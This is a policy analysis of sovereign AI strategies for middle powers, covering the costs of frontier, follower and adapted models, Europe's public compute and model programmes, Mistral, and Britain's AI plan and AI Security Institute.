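Chinese developers had other advantages that most middle powers lack. Their home market is very large, and the leading American laboratories do not sell their models there directly. They could hire from a large pool of engineers at moderate salaries. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at DeepSeek at $100,000–200,000 a year, about half of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay, even after adjusting for living costs. Companies such as Alibaba had cloud businesses and profits from other businesses, and MiniMax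 and Z.ai raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Many Chinese laboratories released open models, so each could learn from the others. South Korea has some of these advantages through its large conglomerates and chip industry, but France and Canada mainly have researchers.

Even with these advantages, Chinese companies may struggle to keep the gap from growing. Export controls limit their supply of chips while American companies build ever larger data centres. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term, when China may make better chips of its own.

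### Three targets with three prices

A government that says it wants "its own AI" could mean any of three projects.

*Matching the frontier* costs roughly $500 billion, Leicht's figure, and the spending continues after four years. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic spends $70 billion a year. A public project could save money at first by serving few customers, but it would then have little revenue.

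*Staying a fixed time behind* is far cheaper, at least to begin with. Over roughly a year up to 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million. A more ambitious follower spending a tenth as much as OpenAI on compute would have needed about $1.6 billion in 2025 and would need $5 billion in 2026. Governments can afford such sums, and European programmes are much closer to this scale than to Leicht's. But the budget has to keep rising with the leader's. Leicht adds in *Import Imperatives* that revenue may go mostly to the developers at the very front, leaving followers with growing costs and little income.

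Cheap competition makes that worse. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) compares M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, at $1.15 per million tokens of output, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 (a token is a word or part of one). A national developer behind the frontier would have to persuade customers to pay more than the Chinese price for a model that may be no better. Patriotic or cautious buyers might do so, and a government can promise to be one of them, but it would then be subsidising the developer through its procurement budget instead of its research budget.

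*Adapting open-weight models* costs very little by comparison. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's reasoning into a smaller model. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter model once on that much text takes under 10²¹ operations, or less than $2,000 of rented chip time. A hundred failed attempts would cost less than one engineer. The main costs are people who understand the task, good local data, and the machines that run the finished model. At the two prices above, a health service that generated a trillion tokens a year would pay about $1.2 million for the cheap model and $25 million for the expensive one.

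An adapted model can be good at a narrow job and still be poor at others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% and 33.8% on the same tests. Developers that adapt models also depend on other companies to release new ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* forecast that frontier capabilities would become widely available in less than a year, but that depends on companies' release plans, which change. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and Meta has gone back and forth between open and closed.

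Leicht thinks the middle target makes little sense as a response to losing access. If Washington keeps the best models from foreigners and those models matter, a follower's models are too weak to replace them, and the follower has less to copy. If Washington allows access, a country can import better models for less. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on sovereign AI but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

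Leicht's two scenarios leave out many cases, such as a country losing access for three months, only to the newest models, or only for government work. A follower would be useful in all of these cases, as long as the frontier premium was small for the tasks in question. Leicht himself has suggested that European allies could share a developer such as Mistral as a fallback. Governments therefore have a reason to put some money into a follower as insurance, and to stop if it falls too far behind. Leicht rightly warns that stopping may be hard, because a champion that is failing slowly can always ask for another year of funding, and governments may make their own offices use an inferior product to keep it in business.

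### Betting on a different architecture

A country that can't afford as much compute as the leaders might look for a kind of AI that needs less. Two laboratories in middle powers are trying to find one. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company in Paris, works on "world models" that learn how physical surroundings behave. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montréal, is looking for safer designs.

There are respectable reasons to fund such work. Leading laboratories have invested heavily in their current methods, and a failed experiment at their scale is very expensive, so they may avoid unusual ideas. A shortage of compute also forces researchers to economise, and DeepSeek developed several efficient techniques under that pressure. The work is also relatively cheap. If Leicht's project had a 30% chance of success, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a $2 billion research programme would need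 only about a one in 800 chance to match it per dollar.

Large laboratories produced most of the breakthroughs behind current language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer architecture, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Leicht expects large laboratories to produce the next breakthroughs too, because the search for new methods also benefits from compute and talent. He thinks bets on new methods are fine as part of a portfolio but too uncertain for a government to rely on.

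The calculation per dollar also leaves out what happens after a discovery. Some innovations, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scales, so a new architecture could help the leaders most. They could copy a published idea within months and use it to train models on far more chips. The country that paid for the discovery would then need billions for data centres at short notice, or would have to keep the method secret while it built them. Secrecy is hard when researchers change jobs often, and American companies can offer the discoverers more money than a public laboratory can. A government that funds such research therefore needs to plan how it will pay for scaling before the research succeeds.

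## What have Europe's programmes bought so far?

By early December 2026, Europe's public programmes had bought a dozen research supercomputers and given first-stage grants to ten small teams, but much else was still only planned. Governments have announced more than €30 billion for computing power and models, but they hope to get most of it from private investors or from an EU budget they have not yet agreed. They have also not settled what they are trying to buy. Some people think Europe mainly lacks investment, others control over its suppliers, and others a laboratory able to train frontier models.

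### Investment, control or a frontier laboratory

In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi estimated that the EU needs an extra €750–800 billion of public and private investment every year, over 4% of its economic output, for areas including energy, defence and digital technology. For AI, he wanted Europe to expand its public supercomputers, open them to start-ups and get AI into industries where European companies are already strong. He thought it was probably too late to build rivals to the big American cloud companies and that trying would take money from better prospects, but he wanted a European option for sensitive data.

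The EuroStack movement, which the economist Cristina Caffarra helps to lead, is much less willing to give up on the cloud. Its supporters want European suppliers at every level of the digital supply chain, including chips, networks, cloud services, software and AI. A 2025 report by Francesca Bria and colleagues estimated the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. Much of the plan depends on public buyers, who would reserve some of their contracts for European companies to help them grow. This would use the same purchasing power that makes the EU's market valuable to foreign companies.

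Those who put frontier models first have a narrower aim. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, argues that other EU programmes can supply the compute and data, but that Europe has no institution to do sensitive frontier research in-house. CFG prefers a public-private non-profit, which could try unusual methods without having to release a product every few months. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at 5% and concludes that countries other than the two leaders could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their resources. Leicht's estimate of around $500 billion suggests that this is barely feasible.

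A hospital in Lyon shows why these groups would spend the same billion euros differently. If it runs a Chinese open-weight model on a French cloud, it gets much of the control that EuroStack's supporters want, but Europe learns nothing about building frontier models. If it uses a frontier model that a European laboratory trained on American chips in an American company's data centre, CFG would be more pleased than Caffarra. The better choice depends on the frontier premium. Control over the cloud is worth more when an older model does the job nearly as well, but if the job requires the newest model, a well-protected cloud is of little use without access to one.

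The Tony Blair Institute tries to avoid the choice by treating digital sovereignty as "leverage, not autarky". Europe would need to own only some things that others cannot easily replace, rather than a bit of everything. That would cost less than EuroStack, but Europe would still have to decide which things to own.

### What the expert forum recommended

In April 2026 the AI Office held the first meeting of its Expert Forum on Frontier AI with European developers, investors, researchers and officials. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, without adopting them as policy. The experts warned that the next one to two years could be decisive.

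Their advice on building models was mostly about market conditions, because private investors pay for frontier AI elsewhere. They called compute and the energy to power it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, better ways to attract and keep talent, and legal certainty about how copyright and data protection law apply to training data. Only some recommended that governments also back a few risky projects with high potential returns.

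The experts regarded models behind the frontier as an imperfect substitute for the best ones, so they also gave advice on access. They wanted the EU to list and protect the assets it could bargain with, such as its market, regulatory strength and industrial base, and to work with partners that have the same problem. They did not treat domestic models as a replacement for regulation or expect Europe to manage without foreign models soon.

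Investors and developers naturally favour more capital and clearer rules on data, so some of their advice is predictable. The emphasis on energy has better support. According to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, a Commission report to the European Parliament in June found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment's work on the cost of delays also supports making grid connections a high priority.

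### What is pledged, committed and running

The table separates what governments and companies have announced from what someone has committed and what already works.

| Programme | Announced | Committed | Working in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | 19 sites and 13 smaller "antennas" | Contracts for individual machines, including €387.8 million for one in Finland | Part of the network, on existing supercomputers |
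| Gigafactories | About €30 billion for up to seven sites | About €1 billion from the EU | Nothing |
| EUROPA | An open model with more than 400 billion parameters | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year | A consortium, chosen in June |
| SPRIND's competition | €125 million, leading to three laboratories | Up to €30 million for the first stage | Ten teams, since July |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion and 100 million GPU-hours a year | About €800 million of private money over five years | Nothing before 2027 |

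The AI factories are the furthest along of Europe's programmes. They are public computing centres, attached to supercomputers, that give start-ups and researchers free help and access to machines. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, runs the programme. It has deployed 12 supercomputers and is still overseeing the implementation of the 19 factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so not all 19 are finished.

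EuroHPC opened the tender for the Finnish machine, LUMI-AI, in May 2025 and signed the contract with the American chip company AMD on 31 August 2026. The machine should be in place in the second half of 2027 (Hart (2026), in *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*). It will have ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI, which would be a big improvement for Finnish researchers. But OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in about the time it will take EuroHPC to go from tender to installation.

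### The gigafactory call

Gigafactories are meant to be much larger, and companies rather than universities would run them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 chips in total. xAI alone had the equivalent of about 600,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. The gigafactories' chips would be newer and faster than H100s, but the sites would serve thousands of users in at least seven countries.

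Of the €30 billion, about €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. As of July, the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member governments are still negotiating.

Even the full €30 billion looks too small for 600,000 chips. Leicht budgets $92,000–100,000 per chip, including the data centre around it. At that price, €30 billion (about $34 billion) would pay for roughly 340,000 to 370,000 chips. However, Leicht deliberately allowed for an inexperienced builder, and a consortium might choose cheaper chips or start small. In preliminary slides from June, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), sites in one of the call's two categories could start with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s.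 The announced sizes are therefore better read as targets for the finished sites than as their capacity at opening.

Governments plan to promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories rather than own them, which gives a consortium a reliable first customer and should make it easier to borrow. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports a Commission estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site. For projects in Lot 1, one of the two categories, the EU offers up to €100 million at first and up to €400 million later, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The first EU contribution is about 2% of the cost of a site, and EuroHPC's preliminary plan was to pay only after accepting the site as finished. Taxpayers therefore lose little if a project collapses, but the consortium has to find almost all of the money first and will ask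 whether anyone besides governments wants to rent the chips.

Governments also have less control as customers than they would as owners. If a gigafactory's owners rent the rest of their chips to an American laboratory, governments can object only as far as their contract allows. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) wants EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud giant holds a dominant position. That would please EuroStack's supporters but exclude the companies with the most money and experience. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will come from America either way.

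EuroHPC has already postponed the call's original deadline of 12 November 2026. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had come in. That was not necessarily a bad sign, since bidders for large contracts tend to submit at the last moment and still had three weeks left. The second extension is more telling, because it shows that governments had asked companies to bid before they could say what they would pay themselves. On 5 November EuroHPC gave Lot 1 until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

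EuroHPC planned to choose the winners early in 2027 and expects sites to open within 18 months of selection. All of them would then be running by about the second half of 2028, though the later deadline for Lot 1 may delay selection. A site that took the full 18 months would open after the one to two years that the expert forum called decisive.

### EUROPA and the German competition

Two smaller programmes fund models instead of data centres. In June 2026 EUROPA, a group of European organisations led by Italy's Domyn, won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium* (2026) describes the goal as an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, at the forefront of AI worldwide. The competition asked for a model with more than 400 billion parameters.

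The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. If the whole network has the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, which is probably about right for the large machines now running, EUROPA would get the equivalent of up to 1,000. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the year's total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and about an eighth of California's threshold for a frontier model. At the rental prices in Denain and Wu's paper, that chip time costs about $13–26 million.

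By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model that used all of its 400 billion parameters on every token could therefore be trained on about 5 trillion tokens with this allotment. Meta used roughly three times as much computation to train a model of that size in 2024. EUROPA can get more from its allotment with a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which only part of the model works on each token, and it may have other machines. But without extra compute, a consortium that must also run experiments has little chance of matching the best models of 2026.

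A parameter count is also a poor target. Mistral released an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters in December 2025, so another large European model would not be new in itself. EUROPA could still be useful in Maltese, Estonian or Irish, where commercial developers have few customers and may do only mediocre work.

Germany's SPRIND, a federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is backing new AI methods. *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025) describes the agency's plan to create at least three European frontier laboratories by skipping the current race in language models. To qualify, a team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. Some of the ten winners are working on AI for robots, others on systems that keep learning as they work, and one is training a model on the weights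 of other models.

The competition has three stages. According to SPRIND (2026), each of the ten teams gets up to €3 million until February 2027. Up to six then get another €8 million each, and up to three get a further €15.5 million each. That adds up to €124.5 million, nearly the whole budget. A team that reaches the final stage receives €26.5 million in total. SPRIND takes no shares in return. In autumn 2028 it will help the winners try to raise €1 billion each.

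Funding the teams in stages lets SPRIND put more money into methods that work and limit its losses on the rest, although giving each team a tenth of the budget would have been simpler. The largest risk comes at the end, because a tenfold saving shown with €26.5 million may not hold at a hundred times the scale, and investors will have to fund the test. European investors have at least become more willing to take such risks. AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion in its first round, and Ineffable Intelligence in London raised $1.1 billion, almost eight times the budget of the whole German competition. Johannes Otterbach, who helped to start the competition, thinks Europe needs thirty such companies, with Europeans holding most of the shares.

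### EFAI and its 100 million GPU-hours

The newest programme is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the Commission's support. EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that publishes its research and explores AI beyond large language models, through projects too slow for venture capital and too expensive for universities. It seems to have grown out of the Franco-German plan that CFG hoped would start early in 2026. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the start date as the second quarter of 2027.

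EFAI is due to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl), have initially committed €800 million over five years. AMD is an American chip company, and its presence among the founders of a European sovereignty project would probably bother EuroStack's supporters more than it bothers CFG.

The official communiqué, the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), confirms the reported figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, but describes it as support that the participating countries are "planning" to give. It uses the word "commitment" only for the private money. *IA*, from Luxembourg's Paperjam, adds that each state's exact contribution is still undecided.

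If the countries do provide it, the calculation is simple. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is about 11,400 GPUs running without a break. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second,

*100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year.*

That is more than California's threshold for a frontier model and 14 times the EU's threshold. The assumed speed is a little high for an H100-class chip. Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35% of peak performance would give between 0.5 and 1.3 × 10²⁶. The older machines in Europe's supercomputing centres would do less computation per GPU-hour, and the newest chips would do considerably more.

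EFAI could not train a frontier model every year and still run the experiments researchers need to decide what to train. Denain and Wu's mid-range training run, with 100,000 chips for 39 days, uses about 94 million GPU-hours, which is almost all of EFAI's annual allotment. If EFAI divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, with about a tenth going to final runs, it could use at most 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest model of the year.

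A frontier developer can also use its chips together on one job. EFAI's computing hours are likely to come from several national supercomputers, where climate modellers and physicists are also waiting for time. Training one large model across distant machines is difficult because the chips constantly have to exchange results. Unless one country sets aside most of a big machine for weeks, EFAI will be much better at running many medium-sized experiments than one very large one.

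The allotment stays at 100 million hours for five years. Even if a leading company only doubled its compute each year, EFAI's compute relative to that company's would fall to a sixteenth of its starting level by the fifth year. Newer chips in the public machines would offset some of this decline. The budget for people is also small. The private commitment is €160 million a year, while Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff, data and other non-compute costs.

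EFAI compares much better with companies that follow the frontier than with those that lead it. Its chip time would cost $150–300 million a year to rent, roughly what MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on a year of research compute. Both produced competitive models on that budget, though MiniMax may have had help from distillation. EFAI has no customers to serve, so it can use all of its compute for research. That is enough to test new ideas seriously, as it has said it will. But CFG, citing Epoch AI, had argued that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could train frontier models from 2027, and €1 billion spread over five years falls well short of that.

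### Mistral as the private test

None of these programmes has yet tested whether a European company can stay near the frontier and cover its own costs. Mistral has been trying to do both since 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, put in €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder with about 11%. American venture funds had led the earlier rounds, and Nvidia also owns shares, so Mistral is French-run and based in France but only partly French-owned.

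In February 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, put its annual revenue, extrapolated from recent months, at more than $400 million, about twenty times the level of a year before. He hoped to pass €1 billion in 2026. This is very good for a three-year-old company, and it shows that some European businesses will pay for a supplier they trust. Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter was about 15 times Mensch's target for the whole year.

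Compute is the bigger worry. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with about 13,800 recent Nvidia chips. McNeil describes the site as one of the EU's largest AI data centres. Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about 25 to 30 times as much.

It is harder to measure how far Mistral's models trail the best, because the gap differs by task. McNeil judged in July that Mistral had not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the American ones, so Mistral probably trails the American models by more than that. A rough calculation supports this. If Mistral reaches 200 megawatts when OpenAI has 12 gigawatts, the compute gap will be sixtyfold. If compute quadruples and efficiency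 grows sixfold each year, as in the earlier table on followers, that gap amounts to a delay of about 15 months. Mistral could shorten the delay by copying published methods or by using a larger share of its compute for research.

Fifteen months is a long time in a market where Chinese developers give away better models. Mistral has responded by selling what a downloaded model does not include, such as engineers who adapt it to a bank's documents, support under European law, and machines in Europe. A company can do good business this way without being a frontier laboratory, so Mistral's revenue is weak evidence that Europe could replace the best American models if it lost access to them.

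### What would count as success

A good sign for the AI factories would be start-ups that train a model there and later pay commercial rates for more computing time. A full schedule proves little, because free computing time will always attract users. LUMI-AI arriving on time in 2027 would also be some evidence of progress, given the delays between tenders and working machines.

A gigafactory will have succeeded if, by the end of 2028, it is running tens of thousands of chips and private customers are renting most of them at an unsubsidised price. If the main customers are ministries, the EU will have bought expensive compute indirectly. It may still want some of that compute for security reasons, but then it should probably own the machines.

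EUROPA would be worth its small cost if public bodies in the smaller language communities chose it over the best Chinese open-weight model because it did their work better, even if it did not beat the best American model. It would also need a funded successor, because a single release would be out of date within about a year.

SPRIND expects most of its ten teams to drop out, so one good result would justify the €125 million. A good result in 2028 would be private investors putting large sums into a winner after checking that its tenfold improvement holds at greater scale. If the winner then moves to California or sells to an American company, Germany will have funded good science without gaining a European laboratory.

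EFAI's first test is whether the seven governments make binding commitments to provide the planned GPU-hours before the laboratory opens. After that, it should be able to hire some researchers away from American companies and produce a method that others adopt. Since EFAI will publish its work, Google or OpenAI could be the first to use such a method at full scale. To prevent that, EFAI would need a European company ready to build on its results, with money and chips already secured, and the gigafactories may not open in time to help.

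Mistral's progress is the easiest to follow, because customers decide every month whether to pay for its models. It would be doing well if it stopped falling further behind the leaders while sales covered a growing share of the cost of each new model. Some governments that value Mistral as insurance could already run a more practical test. A ministry could switch one important service from an American model to Mistral's for a month and measure how much worse the service gets.

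## What has the UK chosen, and what has it gained?

Britain is not part of most of these European programmes. It spends modest sums on computers and start-ups, has put off a law on frontier AI several times, and runs a government laboratory that tests new models with their developers' permission. Of these policies, the laboratory has probably brought Britain the most influence for the least money.

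### Clifford's case for making AI

Soon after winning the July 2024 election, the Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national plan for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) the following January. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He wanted the state to be the best partner for companies building frontier AI, and Britain to have national champions at critical layers of the supply chain. He expected this to bring economic gains as well as influence over the values, safety and governance of future systems.

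Clifford called this an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slows, Britain still has useful data centres and trained people. If progress continues, owning a stake could decide whether Britain helps to shape the technology or leaves those decisions to others. But a country could spend £2 billion, see progress continue, and still own too small a share to have influence, so the bet is less asymmetric than it looks. Clifford's focus on a few critical layers partly addresses this problem, since a small country can sometimes dominate a narrow market.

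His best-known recommendation was to expand public AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030, enough to train several models a year. Programme directors would give large blocks of it to a few projects, because he thought spreading it thinly would achieve little. Private companies would build most of the country's other data centres, and those in "AI Growth Zones" would get faster planning approval and help with power. A new unit would work with companies to increase Britain's stake in frontier AI. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the unit could also create joint ventures and spin out companies.

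Clifford's recommendations on regulation mostly aimed to help the industry. He wanted existing regulators to have more money for AI expertise and to report every year on how they had enabled innovation. He also wanted copyright rules on text and data mining that were at least as competitive as the EU's. The government agreed to 47 of his 50 recommendations and partly agreed to two more. It responded to the copyright recommendation by pointing to a consultation.

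Clifford had asked ministers to keep funding the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing laboratory. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers added a commitment to consult on legislation for the most powerful models and said they intended to make the institute a statutory body.

### What the government has delivered

The government's progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), counted 38 of the 50 actions as met by January 2026. Many of the actions were to publish a plan, appoint someone or launch a scheme, so the count is a weak guide to results. The table compares the main promises with what has happened since.

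| | Promise in January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI compute | At least 20 times more by 2030 | 21 exaflops, with a target of 420 |
| Growth Zones | One at Culham, with others to follow | Five designated |
| Unit for frontier AI | A new team to back national champions | A £500 million venture fund |
| Law on the most powerful models | A consultation, due in spring 2025 | No bill |
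| Testing institute | A statutory body | Still relies on voluntary access |

Public AI compute rose from 2 to 21 exaflops during 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Nearly all of the increase came from one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which the previous Conservative government ordered in 2023. The twentyfold expansion is measured from the 21 exaflops, so most of Clifford's target has yet to be met.

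These figures are peak speeds in low-precision arithmetic, and real training runs are much slower. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. At the useful speed per chip assumed for EFAI, a training run using the whole machine would take about a year and a half to reach California's threshold. Reaching 420 exaflops would require around 110,000 of the same chips, less than a fifth of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and would cut the time to about a month. A British university team could do serious research on such a system, but by 2030 it would be far too small to keep a developer at the frontier.

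The next supercomputers are arriving slowly. In January 2026 the government promised to increase the capacity of Cambridge's supercomputing centre sixfold by the spring. In June, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) still said that the new Cambridge machine "will join" the existing one. The government had not yet opened the tender for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

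Growth Zones are harder to judge because the official figures are mainly forecasts. Ministers expect the five zones to bring in £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. In January they said the zones still had to move "from designation to delivery". The plan for Culham, in Oxfordshire, was to start with 100 megawatts and grow to 500. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have ten times Culham's full planned capacity by the end of 2026.

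Liz Kendall, technology secretary under Keir Starmer, has said that Britain should not try to outrun the United States or China. By that more modest standard, Britain has made some progress. British AI companies raised £6 billion in 2025, up from £3.3 billion the year before, though it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the plan.

### What Sovereign AI has funded

In its first year, the Sovereign AI Unit acted like a small research funder. It gave computing time to a University of Cambridge materials project and £8 million to a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery. In April 2026 it became a venture fund, the UK Sovereign AI Fund, under the venture capitalist James Wise. The fund advertises investments of £1–10 million on market terms, fast-track visas, and up to a million free GPU-hours per start-up.

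By June it had made three equity investments, starting with the AI infrastructure company Callosum, and had allocated more than 3 million GPU-hours to start-ups. At the commercial rates used earlier, those hours were worth about $4.5–9 million. In November it backed Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026), and invested in the defence company Agon (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026).

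Sovereign AI's best-known investment is probably Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), Fractile raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, with other investors including CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company. If Sovereign AI put in £10 million, the maximum it advertises, it would own about 0.2% of Fractile. A stake that small would earn money if Fractile did well, but it would not give the government the power to block a sale.

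Fractile still fits Clifford's argument better than another language model would. If its chips run AI much more cheaply than Nvidia's, other countries will want them, and Britain will have something to bargain with. The fund can't afford a frontier developer. All £500 million would pay for about three of the mid-range training runs costed earlier, with nothing left for the experiments that come before them.

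### A laboratory that companies choose to let in

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers told Parliament that its staff worked on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on free speech or bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This narrower description probably made it easier to cooperate with the new Trump administration.

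AISI has influence because developers benefit from giving it access to their models. A developer that lets AISI's staff test a model before release gets skilled testers, who can draw on partners such as the government's defence laboratory for expertise that a company cannot easily hire. The developer can also tell customers that an independent body has examined the model. The government learns what the next models can do and has time to prepare its own defences.

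The exchange works only while the testers find things that companies miss, so AISI depends on recruiting skilled people. It has more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and received £240 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had tested 30 frontier models. It also chairs an international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate AI, which gives Britain some say in how other countries test models.

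Some of this testing has changed products. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had responded with engineering fixes and further training of its filters. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of one method AISI found for getting round them. These are the companies' own accounts, and a company is unlikely to publicise advice it ignored. But they are more specific than most of the evidence for the EU's influence, and the changes protected users everywhere.

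Neither company described AISI delaying or stopping a release, and AISI has no power to do so. In November 2026 the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, nor does it oblige a company to act when AISI considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

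The access problem was already present by 2024, when another committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although such testing was meant to be a focus of the institute's work. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the government to name any developers that had refused.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers but few people who can test a model, while AISI has the people but has to ask developers for access. A regulator with both would be much stronger, and Britain could have had one if it had passed the law that ministers promised in January 2025.

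### Three weeks without new models

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

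Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The affected models included Claude Mythos 5.1. The interruption ended on about 11 October, after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied Washington (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing the Telegraph). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was becoming more open to international work on AI safety.

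Accounts differ on whether the White House gave an order or made a request. If it was a request, the companies could legally have kept working with AISI but chose not to. Either way, a few weeks matter when developers release models every few months, because testers who see a model only after its release cannot help fix it beforehand.

Britain regained its access within about three weeks. The US government presumably saw some value in AISI's work, or at least in keeping an ally content. A country without a laboratory like AISI would have had no access to lose, but it would also have had much less to offer when it asked for access.

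### The law that has not arrived

Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the bill would make these companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align themselves with the Trump administration. By June 2025 they were planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a delay of at least another year.

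Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has not set a date either. In the autumn of 2026 Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

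Even if Narayan's argument is correct, it would not protect anyone in Britain from a model trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Copyright law may therefore discourage British developers from training models at home while leaving foreign developers largely free to train elsewhere and sell in Britain, which would work against a government that wants national champions.

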